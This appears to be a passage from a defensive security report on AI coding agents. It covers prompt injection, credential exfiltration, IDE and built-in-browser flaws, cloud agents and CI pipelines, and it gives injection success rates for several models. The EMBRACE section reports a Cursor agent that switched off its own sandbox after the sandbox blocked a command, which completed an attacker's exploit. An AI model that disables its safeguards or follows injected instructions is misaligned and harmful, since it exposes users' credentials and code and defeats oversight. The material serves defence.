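All three kinds of boundary usually let some network traffic through, because agents have to download packages and contact their model. An egress allowlist limits where that traffic can go, but data can still leave through a destination that is legitimately on the list, as in the Cowork flaw described earlier.

Cowork's allowlist had to include Anthropic's own service, because the product can't work without it. The sandbox "worked perfectly", as Anthropic puts it, but its network filter checked only where traffic was going, so it let data be uploaded to the attacker's account on that service.

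Anthropic now recommends treating each allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that domain. It had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations, but allowing Anthropic's own domain also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. The token check that fixed this flaw has to run inside the virtual machine, because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's.

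The case also contradicts the earlier claim in *Beyond permission prompts* that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". Anthropic's current documentation says that its sandbox is not "a complete isolation boundary".

The same lesson applies to GitHub and other sites that developers need. Anthropic warns Claude Code users about this, and adds that the sandbox's filter doesn't normally inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to hide which site it is connecting to. A company can install its own filter that decrypts and checks the traffic, but this takes more work, and the filter then has access to everything the agent sends.

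In Claude Code's auto mode, an approved command can get access to extra domains for only as long as it runs. This shortens the time in which something can go wrong but doesn't restrict what the command can do at those domains. If Codex users turn on network access for commands but not the network filter, commands can contact any destination unless an administrator has set a network policy.

### When the user delivers the attack

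In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt, which came in an email that looked like a colleague's request for help. The prompt read like ordinary task instructions but also told Claude to send the user's cloud credentials to an outside server. When Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

The 24-out-of-25 success rate measures how reliably this prompt worked once someone had pasted it, not how many employees would be fooled or how Claude would respond to other prompts. But Anthropic considers the weakness hard to fix in the model because the instruction came from the user. The company says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing.

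Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network access can stop this kind of attack. Claude Code's default sandbox settings would have provided only part of that protection. Commands can read credential files unless the user blocks access, and in Manual mode Claude Code asks the user to approve connections to unfamiliar domains. An employee who already trusts the request may approve it. A strict allowlist would refuse the connection without asking, and blocking access to the credential files would prevent commands from reading and sending them.

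### Flaws that acted before the user trusted a folder

When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code prompts them to confirm that they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that could run a project's code before the developer had answered, because Claude Code processed input from the project during startup. A developer who opened a stranger's project only to review it could therefore be attacked without approving anything.

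Rashidi confirmed two flaws of this kind in the US government's vulnerability database:

| Flaw | Possible effect | Fixed in Claude Code version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536 | Untrusted project code runs on the user's machine | 1.0.111 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Data leaks from the machine, including Anthropic API keys | 2.0.65 |

Anthropic fixed all three flaws it describes by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading or running the project's settings. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands would not have been a reliable defence, because hooks run outside it. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine would have limited the damage to whatever was inside.

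Trusting a folder is still a serious decision after these fixes, because a project's settings can exempt commands from Claude Code's sandbox unless an administrator or the user has locked the relevant settings.

### What a company can enforce

Developers can turn off protections that slow them down, so companies may want to set those protections centrally. Administrators can use managed settings in Claude Code to turn on the sandbox, prevent Claude Code from starting without it, and stop Claude from retrying a blocked command outside it. A project's files then can't loosen the sandbox.

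Developers can still use most of the settings that exempt commands from the sandbox or open extra folders by changing their own configuration, and commands they type themselves can still run outside the sandbox. Claude Code also can't require people to use a container. Anthropic says a container file shared with the team is only a convention, so a company that wants to enforce container use needs separate software to control what runs on its laptops.

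Codex has similar requirements that users can't override. OpenAI says that if a user's setting conflicts with one, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user. Administrators can also limit Codex to approved MCP servers. Each server's identity is checked as well as its name, so that a different server can't use an approved name.

In May 2026, OpenAI described how it applies these controls to its own staff. Codex must run in a sandbox and needs approval to contact unfamiliar domains. Web searches use OpenAI's stored copies of pages instead of live ones, and login credentials stay in the operating system's secure store. However, common harmless commands, such as viewing a pull request, can run outside the sandbox without approval.

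### Logs and the loss of visibility

Ordinary security software can show that a process started or a file changed, but not why the agent acted. So OpenAI also collects Codex's own logs, which record users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and the connections that the network filter allowed or blocked. When the security software raises an alert, an AI system analyzes these logs for the security team, which can then judge whether the activity was expected, an innocent mistake or a real threat.

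Other companies have to turn this logging on, because it is off by default. Even then, Codex leaves out the text of prompts unless the company chooses to include it. Full logs are more useful in an investigation, but they can contain source code and secrets, so they need protection. If a sandbox blocks Codex's network access, Codex can't send its logs to the company until someone allows that destination.

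Running an agent in a virtual machine, as Cowork does, creates a bigger monitoring gap because the laptop's security software can detect only a single process. Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring.

Some virtual-machine products show more of what an agent does. Docker's sandbox, for example, lists the domains an agent has contacted, while SideKernel has no such log. But the agent's logs and a list of domains don't fully replace security software on the laptop, because the logs may show that the agent ran a script without showing everything the script did.

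### Running the model locally

A sandbox doesn't stop Claude Code from sending code to its hosted model. A developer who wants to keep code private from the provider can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. The code can then stay on the machine, although web searches, remote MCP servers and logging can still send some of it elsewhere.

A local model can also simplify network limits. A container around an agent with a hosted model has to allow traffic to the provider, as Cowork did. If the model runs on the same machine, the developer can block all outside traffic for tasks that don't need it.

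Running the model locally does not make the agent's commands safer, however. A local model with access to the developer's files and credentials can delete or misuse them just as a hosted one can. It may also be easier to attack. *AutoPI* (2026) tested standard prompt injections on AgentDojo, a benchmark of mainly office and personal tasks. They succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model running locally, and in 4.1% against Anthropic's hosted Haiku 5.5.

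The gap can be far larger for small models, which are the easiest to run on a laptop. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), attacks hidden in compliance documents succeeded 84–90% of the time against three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but only 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. The three small models were also much older, so their size explains only part of the difference.

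Larger open-weight models do better. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested attacks that aim for a result close to what the user asked for, which makes them harder to notice. The table shows how often these attacks succeeded within three attempts on AgentDojo.

| Model | Open weights | Incorrect result | Harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | No | 10.9% | 4.1% |
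| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Yes | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | Yes | 27.6% | 12.8% |

All three open-weight models were more vulnerable to the harmful attacks than any closed model. But GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on the attacks that caused an incorrect result, and Kimi K3 resisted them about twice as well. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI systems, has also found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to prompt injection than leading American ones.

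Open weights alone don't explain why some models are more vulnerable. In the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, was among the most vulnerable. Model size may also matter. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected 43 real attacks from GitHub and replayed each one once against five models. Four never followed the hidden instructions, but a small, fast model followed them in about one case in five.

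Few of these tests involve coding, and none compares local and hosted models inside the same coding agent on a developer's machine. They still give developers good reason not to relax the sandbox after switching to a local model, especially a small one. A local model may also run without the separate checks that a hosted product adds, such as the probes and automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode.

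## Agents built into the code editor

An agent in a code editor usually runs its commands on the developer's machine, so it can reach the same files and credentials as a terminal agent. Some of the editor's own features also act automatically on the contents of a project's files, and editor makers designed these features when only people wrote those files.

### What the editor adds

Five parts of an editor can increase an agent's exposure:

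- **Settings files.** A project can include its own editor settings, which may specify programs for the editor to run.
- **Automatic features.** An editor may check code, start a task or download a file from the web without a new request from the user.
- **Extensions.** These add-ons run their own code in the editor. According to VS Code's *Use tools with agents*, they can also give the agent new tools.
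- **Built-in browsers.** The agent can use one to preview a web page it has built or to read documentation.
- **Open documents.** The harness can include text from the project's files in its requests to the model.

Text from a project can leave the machine without any attack. *Copilot and VSCode* (Dahlö, 2026) explains that Copilot has to send code to a remote service even to suggest the next line, and therefore advises against keeping sensitive files anywhere in the workspace (the folder or folders open in the editor). Terminal agents also send the files they read, but a developer may not expect autocomplete to send code.

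### How writing a file can run a program

Suppose a project's settings specify which program checks its code for errors. If a developer changes that setting, the editor runs the new program without asking. This design used to be reasonable, because the developer could have run the program anyway.

An agent that has permission to edit a project's files, but not to run commands freely, may still be able to cause a program to run. A prompt injection could lead it to change a setting so that the editor runs a program the attacker chose. The user would not be asked to approve a command, because the agent only edited a file.

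Security researcher Ari Marzouk told The Hacker News that makers of AI editors leave the editor itself out of their threat models (the lists of dangers they design against) and treat its features as safe "because they've been there for years".

### IDEsaster

Marzouk tested this idea in a six-month investigation called IDEsaster, published in December 2025. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with tools for building and testing software. Marzouk found more than 30 flaws, 24 of which received identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Every product tested was vulnerable, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'*.

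The affected products included the editors Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro and Zed, and assistants that work inside an editor, such as GitHub Copilot, Roo Code, Cline and JetBrains' Junie. Claude Code and Gemini CLI, which are mainly terminal agents, were also on the list. The attacks combined a prompt injection, an action that the agent could take without approval, and a legitimate feature of the editor. The Hacker News describes three classes:

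| Flaw | Effect | Products with a CVE identifier | Other products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The editor automatically contacts a web address in a file the agent wrote | Data leaks | Cursor, Roo Code, Junie | GitHub Copilot, Kiro, Claude Code |
| The agent changes the editor's settings | Code runs on the machine | GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code, Zed | Claude Code |
| The agent changes the workspace's configuration | Code runs on the machine | GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code | None listed |

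Both kinds of flaw that allowed code execution depended on the agent's ability to write files without approval. The agent had this ability by default for files inside the workspace, so an attack could succeed without any action by the user.

Anthropic responded to the two Claude Code problems with a security warning, which leaves users to avoid the danger themselves, while Microsoft changed its software to fix CVE-2025-53773, the settings flaw in Copilot. Rashidi, who checked that flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes it as a command injection flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio 2022, with a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. Version 17.14.12 contains the fix. The workspace configuration flaw in Copilot has a separate identifier, so protecting one type of settings file evidently didn't protect the others.

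The flaws found in every product are weaker evidence of a shared design mistake than they would be if the products were fully independent. Cursor is based on VS Code, and several of the assistants run inside VS Code. But Zed and JetBrains' editors have separate origins, and their products had the same classes of flaws. An attack can succeed only if the model follows the injected instruction, and the investigation didn't measure how often attacks would succeed against current models.

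### Built-in browsers and EMBRACE

An ordinary browser treats every web page as potentially hostile. A browser inside an editor has to be more permissive because the agent needs to preview local projects and read what is on the screen. *Rogue MCP servers can take over Cursor’s built-in browser* (Constantin, November 2025) reported that a malicious MCP server could inject code into Cursor's browser and potentially use the editor's privileges.

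The security company Forever Security found that the problem extended beyond Cursor. On 29 October 2026, it published a set of flaws, named EMBRACE, in the built-in browsers of five products. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) lists three rules that the company tested: a web page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser controls the address bar. Each product broke one of these rules.

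| Product | Effect of the flaw | Status on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A web page could get the agent to run code on the machine | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | A page could display a false address | Fixed in version 1.1.29 on 13 October |
| Codex | A local page could read any file on the machine | Not fixed |
| VS Code | A local page could read any file on the machine | Not fixed |
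| Claude Desktop | A local page could read any file on the machine | Unclear |

Claude Desktop is a general desktop app, but its built-in browser had the same weakness as VS Code's. In both products, the check meant to confine a local page to its project folder was incomplete. Codex had no such check. On the researchers' own machine, the attack collected login keys and access tokens after one click on a link that the assistant had supplied and that a developer would have little reason to distrust.

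In Cursor, the user had to press Enter once. Cursor's sandbox first blocked the command, but the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, without being told to by the page. This overeager action completed someone else's attack. The researchers say that success depended on the model, but a sandbox is a weak boundary if the model can turn it off.

Forever Security reported the Codex flaw to OpenAI on 27 July and received no reply. OpenAI later told The Register, a technology news site, that it knew about the problem and was working on a fix, according to KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026). Cursor didn't reply either, and it published no advisory or version number with its fix, so users can't easily check whether they have it. GitHub found and fixed the Copilot flaw before the researchers reported it.

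Microsoft and Anthropic both rejected the reports they received, saying that users had already agreed to trust the project. Anthropic then accepted a report of the same problem from Noma Security, sent a day after Forever Security's report. Spcnet.it's *EMBRACE* (2026) notes that the research doesn't confirm whether Anthropic released a fix.

Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so it benefits from publicity about such flaws. But the fixes from Cursor and GitHub, and OpenAI's acknowledgement, support its findings. KIberblick advises developers not to open unfamiliar local web pages in the browsers of unpatched tools, and to use a regular browser for logins.

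### What it means to trust a workspace

Microsoft added Workspace Trust, the feature it cited in its rejection, in 2021. VS Code (2021) explained that the editor can't tell whether a project's code is malicious, but the user often knows who wrote it. VS Code therefore asks users whether they trust the authors. If they don't, the project opens in Restricted Mode, which disables or limits AI agents, the terminal, tasks, debugging, workspace settings and extensions, according to VS Code's *Workspace Trust*. Zed has a similar mode that stops a project's settings and tasks from taking effect.

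Restricted Mode works well for reading an unfamiliar project, but it is much less useful to someone who wants an agent to work on it, because it turns the agent off. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the EMBRACE research, told Zorz that everyone therefore clicks "Trust" and that the prompt "provides zero protection to the user". That is too strong, since a developer can inspect a project in Restricted Mode before trusting it, but the criticism is fair for people who want the agent to do the inspecting.

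Trusting a project also allows the MCP servers in its configuration to start without another prompt. VS Code advises users to check these servers, along with the project's tasks and hooks, before they grant trust.

A user's trust in a project's authors is also a poor guide to what happens later, because an agent can change the files after the user has answered the trust prompt. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a past flaw of this general kind in Cursor. After a user had approved an MCP configuration once, a poisoned version could keep running code on the machine. The Hacker News reported that in Google's editor Antigravity, a malicious project that the user had trusted could install a backdoor that ran every time the application started.

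### Protected settings and default permissions

A more targeted control is to require approval when an agent edits a sensitive file, which VS Code can do for edits made with supported tools. VS Code warns that this requirement doesn't stop the agent from reading the file, that a command may still change the file, and that modes with automatic approval can skip the check.

VS Code also keeps some settings out of the project. According to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, in Copilot sessions on the user's machine, the rules for which commands can run without approval come from the user's own settings. An agent therefore can't approve its own commands by editing the project's settings. The older Local harness still accepts rules from the project, which is a good reason to stop using it before Microsoft removes it.

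The older harness is also stricter about web access. It can prompt the user for approval before contacting a website and again before adding the returned text to the conversation. Copilot's web fetch prompts only for approval to contact the site, so the user has no separate chance to check the text for hostile instructions.

The defaults inside VS Code depend on which harness the user chooses, even if the model is the same:

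| Harness in VS Code | Default setting | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Manual permissions | The user reviews actions that no rule, saved approval or automatic decision has already allowed |
| Claude | Ask Before Edits | Claude asks before it edits files |
| Codex, direct integration | Default Permissions | Codex edits workspace files and runs routine commands in a sandbox, and asks for further access |

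These are the defaults for harnesses that users select within VS Code. A company's own extension may have different ones. Anthropic says Claude Code starts in auto mode in VS Code, which probably refers to its extension. A developer who switches between the harness and the extension could find that what looks like the same agent runs under quite different supervision.

Copilot users can also turn on a sandbox for commands, but it allows network access by default, whereas the sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code block it by default. The editor's built-in file tools work outside the sandbox, according to VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. The sandbox alone therefore wouldn't stop an agent from changing settings in the way that IDEsaster exploited. If the editor then started a program, that program would probably run outside the sandbox too.

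### Extensions and company policies

Before activating an extension, VS Code prompts users to trust its publisher. This helps users avoid unknown publishers but doesn't limit what the extension can do once it is active. In Restricted Mode, the editor also disables extensions whose developers haven't declared support for Workspace Trust. VS Code's documentation calls this the most security-conscious approach, since nobody has checked how such an extension would handle an untrusted project.

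Companies can restrict which harnesses, tools and permission levels their developers use, but these policies don't carry over from one harness to another. The Claude and Codex harnesses can't enforce the controls a company sets for Copilot, so VS Code disables both when those controls apply, unless an administrator makes an exception. A harness allowed by exception still runs without those controls.

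A tool can still run without a prompt in Copilot after an administrator marks it as ineligible for automatic approval. The policy removes the "Allow all" option from Copilot sessions, but the user may have saved an approval for the tool, or an automated reviewer may allow it.

### Running the project in a container

A development container can protect the rest of the machine even if the user has trusted a malicious project. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* recommends running agents in one.

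An editor's window may run on the developer's laptop while the project's tools run in a container. A flaw in the editor's built-in browser could then still expose the laptop's files.

Separate working copies offer much weaker protection. VS Code can give an agent its own worktree, a second copy of the project's files, so that its edits don't interfere with the developer's. But commands run in that copy have the same access to the machine and the network as commands run in the original.

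### The March 2026 comparison of seven tools

Huang and colleagues compared seven programs that connect to MCP servers. They rated each program's risk from published reports of its flaws and defences, then ran their own tests of tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description.

| Tool | Main setting | Risk rating, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cline | Editor | High |
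| Cursor | Editor | Medium to high |
| Continue | Editor | Medium to high |
| Gemini CLI | Terminal | Medium |
| Claude Code | Terminal | Low to medium |
| Claude Desktop | Desktop app | Low to medium |
| Langflow | Visual tool for building AI workflows | Low to high |

All three editor tools have higher ratings than the two terminal agents. In the researchers' own tests, Cursor was highly susceptible to several forms of tool poisoning, while Claude Desktop had strong guardrails.

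The ratings can't show that the editor caused the difference, because the tools also differ in their models, permission systems and how closely security researchers have studied them. A history of severe flaws raises a tool's risk rating, so a popular product may look worse partly because more people have studied it.

Several of the ratings are also out of date. Claude Code got a low rating partly because the user stayed involved in each action, but users are less involved now that auto mode is the default. Claude Desktop was rated before EMBRACE. Google is retiring Gemini CLI, and Cursor has fixed at least its EMBRACE flaw. The comparison's criteria, such as whether a tool's full input is visible before it runs, are still useful, but developers should check the findings against the version they use.

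### Whether seeing each change makes up for the added features

The main safety advantage of an editor is that developers can easily see what the agent has changed. An editor can display a diff, which shows the old and new text side by side, with the rest of the project a click away. This makes a deleted test or an edit to an unrelated file easier to notice than in a long terminal log. Supported sessions in VS Code also have checkpoints, which can restore files to an earlier state.

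However, the developer may see the diff too late. VS Code's agents can save edits directly to the project, so the file under review may already be on disk. This usually does little harm with ordinary code, which has no effect until someone runs it. But the editor may act on a changed settings file before the developer looks at it, and restoring the old file wouldn't undo what the editor had done.

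The list of changes may also be incomplete. According to VS Code's documentation, its working set, the list of files an agent has edited, misses some changes made by commands, scripts and external tools. The documentation recommends inspecting all changed and new files before merging them, and separately checking for effects outside the project, such as a deployment.

Developers also have to read the diffs, and a better display doesn't give them more time to do so. Huang and colleagues warn that Cursor users may approve a large batch of edits without noticing one malicious command among them. Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, described earlier, showed the same weakness in terminal prompts.

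Reviewing diffs works well for catching faulty code but offers little protection against the editor's automatic features. Developers can reduce that risk by requiring approval before the agent saves changes to settings, tasks and MCP configurations, while still reviewing ordinary code afterwards. Most projects have few such files, so the approval prompts should be rare enough for people to read.

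## Agents running in the cloud and in build pipelines

A cloud agent can't rewrite the settings of a developer's editor or use the logins in their browser, because its commands run on another computer. But it needs to read the project's code and send changes back, so the developer has to give the provider permission to do both.

### A hosted task from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks Codex to fix a failing test and then closes their laptop. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, the task goes through five steps:

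1. OpenAI prepares a container and copies the project into it.
2. A setup script installs the packages that the project needs.
3. OpenAI applies the network setting for the agent, which blocks internet access by default.
4. The agent edits files, runs commands and tries to check its work with the project's tests.
5. The developer gets an answer and a diff, and can open a pull request or ask for more work.

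OpenAI trained the first version of this agent to link its claims to the files it had changed and the commands it had run, so that the developer could review its work more easily.

Claude Code on the web follows a similar sequence, but each session gets a virtual machine, and the agent pushes its finished branch to GitHub. Developers can watch and redirect the agent but can't open a shell in the virtual machine, so if they doubt the agent's report, they have to ask that agent to run any further checks there. According to Anthropic, until Claude pushes its work, the list of changes also leaves out files changed by a command such as a code formatter.

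### Why Codex separates setup from the agent's work

Installing packages usually requires internet access, and private packages may require a password or token. An agent that reads untrusted text is safer without either. OpenAI therefore divides a Codex cloud task into two phases. In the first, a setup script can use the network and the project's secrets. In the second, the agent runs without the secrets and, by default, without network access.

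If a hostile README then misleads the agent, the agent has no stored password to steal and no connection through which to send the project's code. This protection doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack. It does depend on how the team configures the environment:

- Codex removes only values that the team has saved as secrets. Ordinary environment variables stay available for the whole task, so the agent can read a key that someone saved as one.
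- A setup script that writes a secret to a file could leave it there for the agent to find.
- A malicious package may run its own code during installation, when the network and the secrets are both available.

The two phases protect secrets from a misled model, but they don't protect them from malicious code among the project's dependencies.

In *Support Secrets in Cloud Agent Environment Setup Script*, a user of Cursor's cloud agent reported that a token for private packages was missing during setup but available to the agent, the reverse of the Codex design. This is one user's report, and Cursor may have changed its product since, but it is a good reason to test whether setup scripts and the agent can access a secret before storing a valuable one.

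### What internet access restores

In June 2025, eighteen days after launching the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI let users give the agent internet access while it works, according to an update to *Introducing Codex* (2025). Access is still off by default.

In the original design, the agent ran offline, so it couldn't pick up hostile instructions from a web page. Any injection had to come from the project, its dependencies or the environment the user had set up. The agent also couldn't send code to an outside server, damage a remote database or accidentally flood a website with requests.

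Turning on internet access makes all of these possible again. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* adds that the agent may download malware or vulnerable packages, or use code with licence restrictions.

Users can choose how much of this exposure to restore. They can allow particular domains, a preset list of sites that developers commonly need, or every site. They can also restrict the agent to requests that normally retrieve data, which blocks ordinary uploads. Egress allowlists have the same weakness here as on a laptop, because an approved site may accept data from anyone. OpenAI's preset list, for example, includes GitHub.

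An offline agent can still do harm through the code it writes. OpenAI lists a backdoor in the project's code among the possible results of a successful prompt injection. Blocking the network doesn't prevent this, because the backdoor would be in the diff the agent returns, and the reviewer has to find it there.

### How Claude Code protects the Git credential

Removing every credential before the agent starts wouldn't work for an agent that pushes its own branch. Claude Code on the web solves this with a proxy, a server that handles requests between the virtual machine and GitHub:

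1. The Git program in the virtual machine sends its request with a limited credential made for this purpose.
2. The proxy checks that credential and whether it permits the request.
3. The proxy replaces it with the user's real GitHub token and forwards the request.

The real token never enters the virtual machine, so neither the agent nor a malicious package running there can copy it. This protection doesn't apply if the user stores a GitHub token as an environment variable, because Claude Code passes that token to the virtual machine unchanged.

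The proxy prevents theft of the token but not every misuse of it. When Anthropic introduced the design, the proxy also checked that the agent pushed only to the configured branch. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* still described this limit in July 2026. By November, Anthropic had changed the documentation to state that the proxy doesn't limit which branches a push can update. The proxy still blocks deleting a branch or pushing a tag, a label that projects often use to mark a release. It also restricts GitHub API requests to repositories attached to the session.

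A team that relied on the earlier limit now has to set its own branch protection rules on GitHub. Without them, a mistaken or hijacked agent could push to the project's main branch if the user has permission to do so.

Anthropic has also extended the proxy idea to other services. In July, its cloud environments had no dedicated place for secrets. Users can now store an API key outside the virtual machine, and a proxy adds it to requests for the websites they choose. OpenAI recommends a similar approach to developers who build their own agents. The agent can still use a key that it can't read, so a key that only allows it to view test data is much safer than one that allows it to delete live data.

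### How GitHub's cloud agent compares

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has stricter limits on where changes can go. It can push to only one branch, either a new one or the branch of an existing pull request where someone has asked for its help. The agent can't approve or merge a pull request, and the person who asked it to create one can't approve that pull request either. This keeps one careless or compromised account from both requesting a change and approving it.

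| | Codex cloud | Claude Code on the web | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default internet access while the agent works | None | Package registries and other listed sites | GitHub and sites for downloading dependencies |
| Secrets | Available only during setup | Added by a proxy outside the virtual machine | Only those the team gives the agent's environment |
| How changes return | The user can turn a diff into a pull request | The agent pushes to any branch that GitHub's rules allow | The agent pushes to one branch, and a person must merge |

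The secrets entry for Copilot comes from Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*, which adds that the agent can't access other repositories.

Copilot's network filter covers programs that the agent starts through its shell, but GitHub says it doesn't cover MCP servers or setup steps, and that a sophisticated attack may bypass it. When the filter blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command responsible. This can alert the reviewer to unexpected behaviour that the code changes alone might not reveal.

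GitHub also scans the agent's code for security flaws, leaked secrets and vulnerable packages before the agent finishes. These checks may catch some insecure code before a person reviews it, but teams can turn them off.

### What leaves the laptop and what replaces it

An agent running in the cloud can't directly reach the developer's private documents, other projects, saved passwords or office network. The laptop's settings don't automatically carry over, so some protections are lost. Anthropic said in July that security settings installed on a company's laptops don't apply in Anthropic's cloud sessions, while settings the company distributes through Anthropic's servers do. The project's own instruction files, hooks and MCP configuration are generally copied with the code, so a malicious project can still affect the session.

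The provider holds a copy of the code. If the project isn't connected to GitHub, Claude Code can upload it from the laptop, including its full history and any uncommitted changes to tracked files. Old versions may contain passwords deleted years ago. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest they contain credentials, but on native Windows it uploads those changes if Git tracks the file.

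Customers also share the provider's infrastructure, so a flaw in the isolation could let one customer's agent read another customer's code, which can't happen in this way on separate laptops. OpenAI says its containers prevent access to unrelated data, and Anthropic gives each session a fresh virtual machine. Customers can't inspect the provider's internal boundaries, so they have to take much of this on trust. Such boundaries can fail. During OpenAI tests in July 2026, models broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure, although those systems weren't the Codex cloud service.

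Colleagues who use the same cloud environment may share more than they expect. To save time, Codex keeps a prepared container for up to 12 hours, and business users with access to the same environment share it. Anthropic saves a snapshot of the files left by the setup script and reuses it for about seven days. If that script installed a compromised package, later sessions could start with the package already installed, even though each session has a new virtual machine. Anyone who uses an Anthropic environment can also read its ordinary variables.

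Cloud agents also make it easier to leave many tasks unattended. Claude Code's cloud sessions continue after the user closes the laptop, and several can run at once. With the auto-fix feature on, Claude watches a pull request, responds to failed tests and review comments, and pushes a fix when it considers the solution clear.

Claude Code's auto-fix feature replies to reviewers from the user's GitHub account, and the replies are labeled as coming from Claude Code. Some projects start automated jobs when a trusted user posts a particular comment, so a reply could trigger a deployment that the agent has no permission to run directly. Anthropic advises teams to consider turning auto-fix off in projects where a comment can deploy infrastructure.

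Companies that run many sessions need some central control over them. GitHub lets organisation owners set the network filter for all their repositories. Anthropic lets owners create a shared environment with a standard list of allowed sites, but they can't add that list to every environment their staff create.

### How long providers keep code and logs

Deleting a container doesn't delete every copy of what was in it. The provider may also keep the conversation, which can contain source code, command output and any secrets that the agent displayed. Anthropic's retention periods depend on the type of account and the kind of record:

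| Data | Retention |
|---|---|
| Consumer account that allows training on its data | 5 years |
| Consumer account that doesn't allow training | 30 days |
| Standard commercial account | 30 days |
| Local session transcripts in an organisation's compliance records | 6 years by default |

The first three periods come from Anthropic's *Data policies* as of May 2026 and also apply to code and session data in the cloud. The last comes from Anthropic's *API and data retention*, which describes transcripts from users' machines. Running an agent locally therefore doesn't guarantee that the provider keeps less.

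For commercial accounts, Anthropic says it automatically deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions such as legal requirements and enforcement of its usage policy. But in products that let users return to earlier work, it keeps their chats and coding sessions available. A team that wants to remove a cloud session should therefore delete it rather than rely on the 30-day limit. Anthropic says deleting a session permanently removes its data.

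Some companies have an agreement that Anthropic won't retain their prompts and outputs. These companies can't use Claude Code's cloud sessions, which makes sense because a session that a user can close and resume needs saved data.

An agreement with a model provider may not cover the company that runs the agent. In *Retention of cloud agent sessions*, a Cursor customer asked how long the company keeps agent sessions. According to the reply, Cursor's privacy mode and its agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI prevent those providers from storing code or training on it, but the sessions are a separate layer of data. Buyers therefore need to ask both companies what they keep. The 12-hour limit on Codex containers applies to caching, so records of the task may be kept longer.

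### Agents in build pipelines

A build pipeline is a set of automated jobs that test, package and release software. Events in the project, such as somebody opening a pull request, start these jobs. Teams now use agents in pipelines to review code or respond to bug reports. Microsoft (2026) notes that Claude Code's GitHub Action, an add-on for GitHub's pipeline service, can read a pull request's title, description, comments and code changes. In some configurations it can also edit files and open further pull requests.

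Running an agent in a build pipeline is more dangerous than running it in a hosted task, though both use a remote machine. A stranger may be able to start the pipeline job by opening an issue or pull request, and the job may have access to keys for publishing the software or changing live systems. The agent could then read the stranger's instructions while it is able to use those keys.

A job's access to secrets and its permission to make changes depend partly on the event that starts it. The Apache Software Foundation's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions* explains that a normal pull request job gets no secrets and only a read-only token if the change comes from a fork, which is a separate copy of the project. But a job that starts when another job runs can have secrets and permission to make changes, even if the first job had neither. Separating the jobs is therefore safe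 only if the second one treats the first one's output as untrusted.

### A 2026 flaw in Claude Code's GitHub Action

In 2026, a security researcher disclosed flaws in Claude Code's GitHub Action that created a risk of supply chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches users through software they already trust. According to eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk*, Anthropic rated the flaws' severity 7.8 out of 10 and said attackers had exploited some variants before the disclosure. Users can fix the flaws by updating the action.

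The researcher also found that a setting can let people without write access trigger the agent. A badly configured project could then leak its GitHub token and allow an attacker to gain further permissions. Updating alone may not remove this danger, so teams also have to check their configuration.

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version of the command-line tool made by Cline, a coding agent company. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says the only change was an added script that installed OpenClaw, the personal agent described earlier. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later and revoked the token.

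Cline emphasises that OpenClaw is legitimate software and that the release contained no malicious code. But people who installed the tool also got a second program they had not asked for, which can run commands and read email. An attacker with the same token could have published something far worse.

Cline then switched its publishing process to OpenID Connect (The Hacker News, 2026). The pipeline now proves its identity each time it publishes and receives a short-lived credential, so the team doesn't have to store a permanent token. This makes a stolen credential less useful, but a hijacked job with permission to request new credentials could still misuse them. eSecurity Planet therefore recommends restricting which jobs have that permission.

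### Controls for agents in pipelines

The published advice consists mostly of ordinary access controls, and each one leaves some harm possible:

| Control | How it helps | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tokens | The agent has only the permissions its job needs | Misuse of those permissions |
| Restricted triggers | Strangers can't start the agent | Hostile text in material that a trusted user asks it to read |
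| Protected branches | The agent can't push directly to important branches | Leaks, and changes to other branches |
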